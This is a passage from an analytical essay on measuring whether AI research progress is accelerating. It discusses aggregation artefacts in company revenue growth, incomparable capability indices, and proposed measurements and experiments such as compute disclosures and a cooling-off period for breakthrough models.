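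Even a perfect measurement of whether AI progress is accelerating now would not show whether it can keep accelerating. Tadepalli defines a software explosion by what happens in the long run, as AI technology advances without limit. In that model, cheaper AI workers can make progress accelerate for a while, until the tasks that only people can do hold it back. A feedback loop that will eventually be strong may also look weak at first, because doubling AI's efficiency adds little to total research while AI does only a small part of it.

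Combining companies can create acceleration that none of them has. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten. As a simple example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold:

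| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 3.6× |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 4.8× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 6.7× |

If two companies grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their total rises every year because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. A chart of the best AI model at each date can similarly show progress speeding up when the lead passes from one company to another, even if neither company is improving faster than before.

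The companies' own measures are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind reports a steadily rising index and the number of rounds of instructions that AI needs, while Anthropic reports an accelerating index and the share of work that AI does under high-level supervision. AI capability has no scale on which every point means the same amount of improvement, as Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026), so one index could rise steadily and the other could accelerate even if both companies' models were improving in the same way.

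When the data are incomplete, people interpret them according to their expectations. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on automating AI research, describes how observers disagree about the same use of AI in laboratories. Some see the beginnings of fully automated research, and others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Measurements that would help most

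Better figures for efficiency at the frontier would probably help most, since that efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. A company could publish how much computing power each new model needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks, and how much its predecessor needed. Separate figures for easy and difficult tasks would show whether efficiency also improves on the work that is hardest to automate.

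Companies could also publish how much computing power they use for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. These totals would help greatly in settling the dispute between METR and Tadepalli over Anthropic's surge. Competitors would learn less from them than from the details of an algorithm, though Anthropic might still consider them confidential.

Generation times need a consistent definition. A company could record when each model began contributing to research and how much of its improvement over its predecessor depended on the predecessor's work. The dates would show whether the time between generations was getting shorter, and they would be more informative than a list of product launches.

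Experiments could separate causes that rise together in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill suggested choosing computing budgets at random, which would show how much research depends on chips. To separate the effect of more copies from the effect of a better model, an evaluator could give the same unsolved problems to one, a hundred and ten thousand copies of both an old and a new model. More hardware could have replaced the improvement in intelligence only if the old model caught up with the new one as the number of copies rose.

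A policy proposal could provide another test. Huxiu reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a mandatory cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days for breakthrough models, during which a company could not use its newest model to develop the next one. If research slowed sharply while staff and computing power stayed the same, the newest model must have been contributing a lot. But two or three months might be too short to affect the finished models, so researchers would need to measure the improvements found each week as well as the next release's scores.
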